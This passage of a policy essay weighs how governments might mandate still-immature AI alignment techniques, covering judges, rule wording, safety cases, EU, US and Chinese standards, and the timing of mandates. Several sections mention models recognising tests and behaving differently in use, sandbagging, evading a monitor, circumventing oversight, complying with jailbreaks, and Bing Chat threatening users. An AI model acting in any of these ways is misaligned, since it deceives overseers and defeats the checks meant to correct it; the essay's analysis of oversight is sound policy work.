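Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that approved drugs have unexplained side effects and that governments regulate for earthquakes and climate despite much uncertainty. But they argue that these fields use the best causal theory available and revise it when something goes wrong, whereas deep learning has no theory to revise. This overstates the difference, because although researchers can't explain a whole model, they have limited causal claims that experiments can overturn, such as the claim that unlearning hides knowledge without removing it.

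Part of the objection still holds, because random sampling can't justify conclusions about conditions outside the sample. Attackers don't choose their prompts at random, and a sample taken this year can't include next year's models. Repeated testing also weakens the evidence, because developers who keep changing a model until it passes may fit it to quirks of the test. Stanovsky and colleagues note that this has happened even with hidden benchmarks. A result can therefore support a rule for models and uses like those tested. To apply that rule to stronger models, regulators would also need an account of why the technique works, ideally one that had predicted the results on a new model before anyone ran the test.

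They propose to stop relying on benchmarks for high-risk uses and to require a person to oversee and take responsibility for every AI decision. For low-risk uses, they suggest warning labels like those on cigarettes. They recognize that the human overseer could become a "rubber stamp". That risk is especially serious for AI systems whose work people can't check, and any oversight technique meant to help would need its own test.

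### Developers and an industry standards body

Someone also has to judge whether a technique has met the pass mark. None of the main candidates is free of conflicts of interest.

| Possible judge | Main advantage | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows its models best and has full access | Loses money if a release is late |
| Industry standards body | Can pool the expertise of several companies | Depends on those companies for money |
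| Government institute | Earns nothing when a model passes | Answers to politicians |
| Licensed private verifier | Can specialize in testing | Needs developers to keep hiring it |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination, and the company thinks each developer should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their findings. They would gain much of a developer's knowledge but might lose some independence. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who have a desk and go to staff drinks become friends with the people they are supposed to criticize. Anthropic could also still redact proprietary or security-sensitive material, but not findings that are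 merely unfavorable.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has suggested AI companies test one another's models. Rivals have the expertise, but a company that fails a competitor's model knows the competitor will soon test its own, which could lead to retaliation or mutual leniency.

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind and is now its chair, published the most developed plan for an industry body in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under federal supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before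 release. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train models to pass them.

Under this plan, passing would become a condition of release in the US once the assessment protocol "is shown to be effective and robust". The essay doesn't specify who would judge whether the tests are mature enough or what evidence would be sufficient. If the body made that judgment, the people who designed the protocol would be judging their own work. The protocol would also be updated quarterly, and evidence that one version is robust may not apply to the next.

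The US Treasury considered a version of the plan in which the testing body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Fortune (2026) explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations. The SEC's expertise is in financial markets, so it might struggle to tell whether a body that tests AI models was doing a good job.

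That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to set up the body themselves, without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The companies haven't said what enforcement powers it would have or decided whether it would test models itself.

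Losing the government supervisor removes an important safeguard from Hassabis's design. Smaller companies worry that the largest developers could write standards that only they can afford to meet. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has a commercial interest too, but the concern is reasonable, because a company that helps decide which technique is ready could favor the one it already uses.

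### Government institutes

Amodei would give the final decision to a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A government agency doesn't lose customers by failing a model, and it can legally enforce its decisions.

The US institute closest to this role is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already evaluates models. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). People in the industry told reporters that CAISI lacks the expertise and funding to examine the most advanced models. They may be right, but companies that want their own standards body have a reason to criticize CAISI. More money for CAISI would address the complaint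 just as well as a new organization would.

Secrecy is also a problem. The White House lets companies submit models for government review before release, but it hasn't published the process or explained which models are eligible, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Outsiders can't check whether the review uses a mature technique. They also can't tell whether officials passed a model on the evidence or to keep the country's companies ahead.

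### Licensed private verifiers

Private verification is meant to combine government authority with private expertise. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, favors a system in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organizations to check whether developers achieve them. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to secure the outcomes could lose its license. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a similar system in 2023, in which verifiers could also penalize developers. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that verifiers would inspect.

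Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares these verifiers to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten their survival. An agency that turned business away would have lost market share immediately.

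Supporters of private verification reply that verifiers couldn't lower the standard because the government would set the outcomes. They also expect competition to reward verifiers that find better ways to measure safety, and the threat of losing a license to discourage carelessness. Freedman also argues that the arrangement would insulate factual questions from political ones.

These replies work best when failures come to light quickly. If a certified model starts giving dangerous medical advice, the government can trace the mistake to the verifier and act. But hidden misalignment might not appear for years, if ever, and until then a careless verifier's record would look the same as a careful one's. Protection from lawsuits makes a lenient verifier even more attractive, because an easy pass also saves the developer money in court. Scholl also doubts the political argument, because good evidence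 that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests, but verifiers could compete on accuracy instead. A regulator could secretly send them a mix of sound models and models with planted faults, and give more work to those that caught more faults with fewer false alarms. This would reward better techniques without letting the developer choose its verifier. It would also produce detection rates that a standards body could use to decide whether a technique was ready, although a verifier might get better at finding planted faults without getting better at finding natural ones.

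For now, developers hire the testers, including under the White House accord. Making testers independent wouldn't be enough, though. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behavior without other steps, including measurement standards, a way to report failed checks outside the company, and a requirement to fix the problems that tests find.

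## Wording a requirement around a technique that is still changing

After choosing a pass mark and a judge, a government still has to write the requirement. It can name a method, set a result or state a principle. The invented wordings below show each option for a requirement meant to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons.

| Type | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Method | Developers must use RMU to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses |
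| Result | After $10,000 of further training, a model must score no more than 35% on a set virology test |
| Principle | Developers must reduce the risk that a model helps anyone make a biological weapon to an acceptable level |

The method rule is the easiest to check, but it would still require developers to use RMU, which looked good in early 2024 until later experiments reversed its effects with a little further training. The result rule lets developers switch to a better method, but it works only if the virology test measures the right thing. The principle needs neither a proven method nor a proven test, but it lets each company decide what "acceptable" means until a regulator objects.

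### Choosing how specific to be

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from specific rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, to principles, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. Scholars disagree about whether requirements that specify a result are a kind of principle or a separate category. The paper places each requirement on the spectrum separately, because a law can sensibly be precise about reporting and vague about testing.

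A requirement should be no more specific than the answers to four questions allow. The table applies these questions to a hypothetical duty to run interpretability audits.

| Question | Answer for interpretability audits | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| How well do people understand the risk? | Poorly, since nobody knows how common hidden misalignment is | A principle |
| Is it clear what behavior would reduce it? | No, since tools that help on some models hurt on others | A principle |
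| How important is legal certainty? | Fairly important, since a failed audit could delay a release | A rule |
| Do companies' incentives match the public interest? | Only partly, since delays cost them money | Either |

The last answer is ambiguous because a company that wants to do the minimum can exploit both wordings. It can interpret a principle in its own favor, or follow a rule to the letter and ignore its purpose. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that such companies need close oversight either way.

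Whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail depends on four more questions: who has the expertise and information, who can update the text quickly, whose incentives match the public interest, and whether the higher body can supervise the lower one. Regulations are normally more specific than the laws they implement, and standards are more specific still. But a standards body isn't always the right place for detail, because its many members can take a long time to reach consensus and companies may dominate the process.

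Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government had listed in 2023. They found that reporting requirements could already be quite specific, because it was fairly clear what governments should ask for. Security requirements could be moderately specific. Requirements to test models for dangerous capabilities had to stay abstract at every level, including voluntary standards, because no best practices existed and developers knew best how to bring out their own models' abilities.

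They suggested that standards for preventing misuse set objectives, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), without prescribing how to reach them. One reason was that techniques were already changing. Developers had mostly trained models to refuse harmful requests using human feedback, but research in 2024 suggested that acting on a model's internal representations of harmful behavior might work better.

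Overall, they advise starting with principles and close supervision, building up regulators' expertise, and becoming more specific as best practices emerge. Of the seven assumptions they list behind this advice, the most doubtful for alignment techniques is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. That is plausible for security, where an expert can look at a company's controls and find the gaps. But to judge whether an interpretability audit is adequate, a regulator needs to know how many faults the audit misses. It lacks the same information when writing a rule, so choosing a principle would postpone the problem without making it easier.

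Requirements can also become less specific. US nuclear regulators began with detailed rules meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. The rules didn't prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and they were widely considered too burdensome. From the 1990s, the regulator moved toward principles. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology first. In AI, the companies have most of the expertise. This is a reason to be wary of detailed rules for AI, since even regulators with more expertise than the industry wrote rules that disappointed.

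### Safety cases as an alternative to rules

A principle is easier to enforce if companies have to explain how they met it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers do this by writing a safety case, an argument that a system is safe, for each of their most advanced systems. The developer chooses its own methods, but if its argument doesn't convince the reviewer, the reviewer treats the system as unsafe.

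Other industries adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that following design rules hadn't made companies think comprehensively about safety. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say they can give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and to review.

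The paper sketches a case for a current AI model. Its safety objective is a chance below one in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, as well as some additional training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. An expiry condition like this is useful for any technique that may stop working on a stronger model.

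Buhl and colleagues list six conditions that favor safety cases over precise rules:

- Experts can't say with confidence which actions would make the risk acceptable.
- Rules are hard to change once they exist.
- Developers know much more than regulators.
- The activity is very risky.
- The requirement covers few developers.
- Those developers can afford the cost.

They think most of these hold for the most advanced AI systems. The same list indicates when precise rules could take over. If experts come to agree on how to test unlearning, for example, and regulators can run the test themselves, regulators have much less reason to review a different argument from every developer. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases could help regulators write rules for models behind the frontier by showing which practices work. A regulator could then apply precise rules to the kinds of model it understands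 and require safety cases for the newest ones.

This flexibility makes reviews less consistent. Two reviewers may disagree about the same argument, outsiders may not get to read it, and a regulator that depends on companies for information may become too sympathetic to them. A safety case also can't be stronger than its evidence. Developers couldn't show a failure rate of one in 10 million per year by trial alone, because that would take about 30 million years of operation without a failure. They would have to argue instead that the model lacks dangerous abilities. When a model has those abilities, the case will depend on techniques such as oversight and audits, and including an immature technique in a safety case doesn't make it more reliable.

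### The EU's "state of the art"

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. It says developers will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced technique can conclusively rule out the risk. The phrase recurs in the specific duties on testing models and estimating risk.

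The glossary of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines best practice as what developers of the models it covers accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at a given time. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice." A requirement tied to the state of the art therefore becomes stricter as research improves, without anyone amending the text. But a developer can't look up the state of the art in hidden-fault detection, and experts would disagree about it. On some models in AuditBench, for example, ordinary chat was better than most specialized tools.

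The code doesn't require any particular alignment technique. It mentions model organisms as one way to evaluate a model, and filtering training data as one way to make a model safer. Its requirements for safeguards concern results. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as further training by an attacker. This is close to the restoration test for unlearning, but the code sets no attack budget or pass mark. Testers must also use techniques that reduce the risk of sandbagging and must draw out at least as much ability as the relevant attackers could. Where appropriate, they get access to the model's internal activity, so a developer could comply by running an interpretability audit.

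The code is much more specific about cybersecurity. It names multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security and background checks on certain staff, but a company may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. The drafters named techniques where the field had mature ones, which is strong evidence that they weren't avoiding detail for its own sake. The code isn't independent support for the framework of Schuett and colleagues, though, because Markus Anderljung was an author of that paper and a vice-chair of the group that drafted part of the code.

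Even a developer that uses the state of the art may proceed with a release only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety margin to allow for weak tests and for safeguards that attackers might get around. This condition is a valuable protection when the best available technique is poor. Its weakness is that the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk, though it has to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

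In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is left enforcing definitions it has little power over. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request in OpenAI's capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but didn't identify it in its report as a value judgment about which error is worse. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers make such judgments and require them to explain each one, without telling them what to decide.

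That would make it easier to compare companies, but somebody at the AI Office would still have to recognize a bad explanation. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to review the code regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will interpret "state of the art". Developers also don't have to use the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can show compliance with the law in other ways.

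### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The provision closest to alignment requires them to describe how they manage risks from using their own models internally, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The law doesn't require an interpretability audit, unlearning or any method of scalable oversight.

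A company can, however, make a technique legally binding on itself. If its framework promises an interpretability audit before each release, it breaks the law by skipping one. This makes public promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Before the law passed, their policies had much in common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every company policy it examined in 2024 set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and committed the company to testing for those capabilities.

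The rationale for SB 53 is that governments need better evidence before they can write better rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that the law relies on companies to choose their practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. This arrangement is sensible for an immature technique, provided that companies disclose details such as detection rates and failed tests, because a regulator would learn almost nothing from a statement that a company "uses interpretability".

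New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further and prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. The ban was a principle with serious consequences, but there was no agreed way to measure that risk.

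Illinois has a similar law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors can check whether a company did what it promised without looking inside a model or having a reliable way to find hidden misalignment, much as a financial auditor can confirm that a company followed its investment policy without knowing whether the investments were wise.

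### Watermarks required before shared tests existed

Governments have already imposed requirements that involve immature techniques outside alignment. One such technique is watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated text, images, audio or video so that software can identify the content later. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark generated content in a form that software can read, and gives watermarks as one example. The marking must be robust "as far as this is technically feasible". A California law requires a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", with a similar exception for what isn't feasible.

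*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) found that no law, nor any standard or code under one, defines how robust a watermark must be. Laws normally leave out such numbers. The Americans with Disabilities Act doesn't mention a web standard, for example, but the rules under it require compliance with a published one. Watermarking had no such standard to cite. The EU's separate code on marking AI content doesn't name a technique because no single one has all four properties the law requires. Until common benchmarks exist, companies test their watermarks with their own methods.

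Nemecek and colleagues tested four watermarking systems from Google and Meta on five outputs each, before and after ordinary edits such as paraphrasing a text, compressing an image or changing the speed of a recording.

| Content | Detected before edits | Detected after edits |
|---|---|---|
| Text and audio | 9 of 10 | 1 of 20 |
| Images and video | 10 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The sample is tiny, and openly available models stood in for some commercial products. The text result is also less dramatic than it looks, because the unedited texts scored only 0.505 to 0.527 against a detection threshold of 0.52, which left hardly any signal for the edits to destroy. Still, the contrast between types of content is large enough to show that the same legal wording covers some systems that survive routine edits and others that don't. A company using either could say that it had done what was technically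 feasible.

The mandates may have changed what companies do. OpenAI had held back a text watermark for years, and the one it introduced in 2026 operates only in the EU or for users who opt in. But there is little evidence on whether people are now better at recognizing AI-generated material. Partial labeling could even backfire. Nemecek and colleagues cite research showing that when only some misleading content is flagged, people become more likely to believe the rest.

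Nemecek and colleagues would replace the vague wording with a minimum detection rate at a fixed, low false alarm rate on a named set of tests, and have an accredited auditor check the results. Their scoring guide gives a top score for detecting at least 95% of marked content with false alarms on 1% of unmarked content, and at least 90% with false alarms on 0.1%. They note that research benchmarks already exist for text, images and audio, so the remaining work is mostly to combine them and agree on a passing score. Interpretability audits are further behind because nobody has a set of naturally faulty models to test them on.

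### China's numerical refusal rates

China took the opposite approach and specified numbers early. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and largely follows a technical document from February 2024. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies generally have to pass a security assessment before they can register a public chatbot, and the standard sets out what that assessment should cover.

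| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| General questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test is a good idea because without it a developer could pass by making the model refuse almost everything. The listed risks range from discrimination to violations of "core socialist values", so the standard is partly a tool of political censorship. The same structure could work equally well for requests about weapons.

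The standard gives no reason for choosing 95%, and a sample of 300 questions is too small to measure a model's refusal rate precisely. Assuming the questions are independent, a model that refuses exactly 95% of the questions it should refuse will pass about 57% of the time, and one that refuses only 93% will pass about 10% of the time. A developer that tested the 93% model on ten fresh samples would have about a two in three chance of passing at least once. A larger sample would reduce the noise, but a 95% refusal rate would still be far too low when a failure could kill people.

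The standard has made registration workable on a large scale. By the end of March 2025, China's internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services, most of them while the 2024 document was in use. Companies can therefore meet the requirements, but this isn't evidence that their services are safer. The most relevant outside evidence comes from CAISI, a US government institute, which tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, one of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI is part of a rival government, and it tested downloadable weights, which may lack the registered service's filters. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model that refuses plainly worded questions will also refuse users who try to get around its refusals.

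The standard also lets companies prepare their own question banks, which gives them an obvious way to make the test easier. Regulators can run additional questions, and those results deserve more weight because the companies didn't choose the questions.

### How Volkswagen beat a fixed test

Even a good limit can fail if companies know exactly how the regulator will measure it. US law limited the nitrogen oxides a diesel car could emit, and regulators tested new models in a laboratory, on a driving cycle that every manufacturer knew. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

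Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million cars worldwide that reduced their emissions during official tests, and the cars passed those tests for years. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment on diesel cars, measured their emissions while driving, and found that they were higher than in the official tests. They published the results in 2014. Nemecek and colleagues use the case to argue that a fixed test protocol isn't enough. Schuett and colleagues cite it as an example of how companies can game specific rules.

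The emissions limit was clear and Volkswagen's software was already illegal, so the weakness was in how regulators checked compliance. The EU now adds tests on public roads to the laboratory cycle. A principle such as "Keep emissions reasonable" would have been even easier to evade than the limit.

An AI company could do something similar without breaking any law, by training a model on prompts that resemble the official ones. Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect the test, but GPT-5.2 could already identify nearly all the traditional tests whose transcripts it saw. If training rewards good behavior mostly in situations that look like tests, a company could unintentionally end up with a model that behaves differently in use.

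A regulator can publish the limit and keep the test questions secret, as examiners do with school exams. It can change the questions often, repeat the test after release, and compare the results with a sample of real use. Nemecek and colleagues also recommend checking that the settings a company submits for certification match the ones in its product, since a company could submit a stronger watermark than it deploys. With secret tests, a company can't be sure in advance that it will pass, but that uncertainty is acceptable if the limit is public and the company can challenge a result.

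### "Adequately demonstrated" in US pollution law

Section 111 of the US Clean Air Act contains a legal test of technical readiness that is more than 50 years old. Under it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission limits for new factories and power plants. Each limit must reflect what a plant can achieve with the best system of emission reduction that the agency, after considering cost and some other effects, finds "adequately demonstrated". The phrase sets no threshold for how much demonstration is adequate, so courts have had to decide.

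In 1973, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, said in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* that the EPA could project from existing technology but couldn't rely on a "crystal ball" inquiry. In *Essex Chemical Corp. v. Ruckelshaus*, decided the same year, it described an adequately demonstrated system as "reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient" and not exorbitantly costly. The EPA could set a limit that plants weren't yet routinely meeting, but not one that was purely theoretical or experimental.

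Later cases dealt with when the EPA could apply evidence from some plants to others. In *National Lime Association v. EPA* (1980), the court sent a set of limits back because the agency hadn't shown that the plants it tested represented the whole industry. In *Lignite Energy Council v. EPA* (1999), the court let the agency extrapolate from one kind of boiler to another because the agency had good reason to expect similar performance.

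Alignment techniques would have trouble meeting this test. *Deep Ignorance* tested data filtering on models of 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion. A court following *National Lime* would ask why results on the small models should apply to the large one. It would be hard to call interpretability audits "reasonably reliable" when the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models was 22.2%. Debate has kept training stable on mathematics problems, so an agency might defend a narrow requirement there, but extending it to subjects without checkable answers would come close to crystal-ball speculation.

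Regulators can still disagree about whether a technology is "adequately demonstrated." In 2024, the EPA found that capturing 90% of a power plant's carbon dioxide met that standard. In June 2025, under a new administration, it proposed to find that it didn't, although the technology had not changed much. An AI law that used the same phrase would need to specify what evidence counts, such as independent replication on models close in size to those the law covers.

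The rest of Section 111 may be more useful to copy than its famous phrase. The EPA bases its limit on what a demonstrated technique can achieve, but it generally can't force a plant to install that technique, so companies are free to use a better method. If measuring emissions isn't feasible, the agency may require particular equipment or working practices instead. A company can also apply for a temporary waiver to try a promising system that isn't yet adequately demonstrated.

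For unlearning, this would mean limiting how much knowledge an attacker can restore and letting developers choose how to meet the limit. The regulator would set the limit at a level that at least one method has met in independent tests. For hidden misalignment, where no one can measure the result, the regulator could only require working practices, such as giving auditors access to the weights and time to investigate. The EPA normally has to review its limits at least every eight years, but an AI regulator would have to do so far more often because AI companies replace their models every few months.

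## Mandating now or waiting

Even a well-worded requirement can come at the wrong time. If a government mandates an alignment technique before anyone knows whether it works, companies may spend years following a bad method. If the government waits, people may suffer harm that the technique would have prevented. In 2026, US officials had to make decisions like this with very little preparation.

### Release limits without a known standard

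In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Officials quickly went further, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company disabled both for everyone. Officials had reportedly raised no objection when Anthropic told them it planned to release Fable 5. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials approved access one customer at a time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

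Dean Ball, who used to work on AI policy in the White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. He was too pessimistic in expecting officials to refuse every public release until they had a safety standard. Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch* reports that the government lifted its limits on Anthropic's models in less than three weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after a review by CAISI. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks. But officials gave these approvals before they had finished their testing framework, so the next developer couldn't learn from the approvals what it would have to show.

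The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details when officials invited them to a briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The framework remains confidential. The administration has since declined to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

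The White House accord of September 29 takes a lighter approach, which the president called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It had no deadlines until December 3. Each of the six companies now has to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each has to set minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan notes that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

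CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the controls must "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". The companies therefore have four months from signing the accord to write minimum standards for alignment, which nobody can yet measure well. The government's new AI task force is due to report on AI's risks around February 1, too late to help them.

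### What an early mandate can cost

The most serious drawback is false reassurance. Credit ratings before 2008 are one example, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives another. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions, and this record was one reason engineers neglected warnings before the tenth, in 1986, when the shuttle broke apart. A long series of passed alignment audits could have the same effect, whether the models were sound or the audits were missing their faults. Nobody has measured how much AI companies relax after passing an audit, so the size of this effect is a guess.

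Under the accord, a company could soon truthfully say it has an independent auditor, even though the auditor has no agreed method and may not have finished any work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's provisions on independent assessment a "giant loophole". Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the concern is reasonable.

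Compliance also takes money and expert time. Financial auditors charge public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average, according to a rough estimate in Ball's February essay for Hyperdimensional, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. If AI audits cost a similar share, large developers could easily afford them. Expert time is harder to find. OpenAI had to send technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions about GPT-5.6. CAISI gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If specialists have to administer a weak test, they have less time to develop a better one.

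A mandate that delays releases also costs money. Developers recover much of their training costs in the first few months after release, while a model is still among the best, so Ball considers each week of delay expensive. Ball noted that the essay didn't represent OpenAI's views, but every large developer has an interest in this argument.

A mandate can also lock in a weak method. Companies build their procedures around it, auditors train in it, and everyone who has paid to comply has a reason to defend it. Ball warned in June that a safety standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September.

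*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a mathematical model of companies deciding when to adopt AI, suggests when this cost will be highest. It shows that the prospect of better AI can be a reason to hold off on full deployment, especially when a company can't easily replace parts of the system it has installed. Standards also differ in how easy they are to change. An agency can replace a test listed in an annex much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

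Early rules can entrench companies as well as methods. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out when the White House previewed its testing framework. The large companies that attended could start preparing for a test that smaller ones had never seen.

### What a late mandate can cost

While a government waits, people go without whatever protection the technique would have given them. People may already be trying to misuse AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had stopped several potential attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But waiting does harm only if the mandated technique would have prevented such misuse, and nobody knows whether an immature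 technique would.

Waiting for evidence can also leave developers with little reason to produce it. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues attribute this to the company's interest in good public relations. They also quote a legal guide that warns companies about putting known dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If companies keep their failures to themselves, regulators may never get the evidence they are waiting for.

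These examples show the incentive but not how strong it is. Some developers publish unflattering results without a mandate. OpenAI reported that its deployment forecasts did no better overall than assuming no change, and Anthropic published the rate at which its model evaded a monitor.

A government that waits too long may write rules in a hurry. Ball says that people in AI policy had spent three years trying to prepare the government not to overreact when serious risks appeared. About seven months before the June restrictions, a leaked draft executive order had dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". Officials then restricted two companies' models within a month and wrote a testing framework in under two months. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that they finished it weeks after rogue AI agents had breached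 companies. This is a clear case of a government acting before it had worked out a standard, but the framework concerns hacking ability, not alignment, and one episode can't show that late rules are usually bad.

### When a demand for evidence becomes a way to delay

The arguments for waiting so far all rest on a lack of evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that industries have often used this reasoning to avoid regulation. In debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies that stood to lose money cast doubt on the science and called for more research. S.J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run such a campaign and later turned against it. Green wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

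Casper and colleagues see signs of the same thing in AI. In a 2024 article, 17 researchers argued that policies involving a large commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the researchers, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't list. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

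However, a self-interested argument can still be correct, and the tobacco comparison only partly fits alignment techniques. In 1964, the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so companies that later called for more research were disputing strong evidence. For alignment techniques, the evidence really is missing. Asking for proof that a particular audit works is also different from asking for proof that AI is dangerous. Someone who is very worried about AI can reasonably ask for proof that an audit works, because a bad audit would leave the danger in place while making people feel safer.

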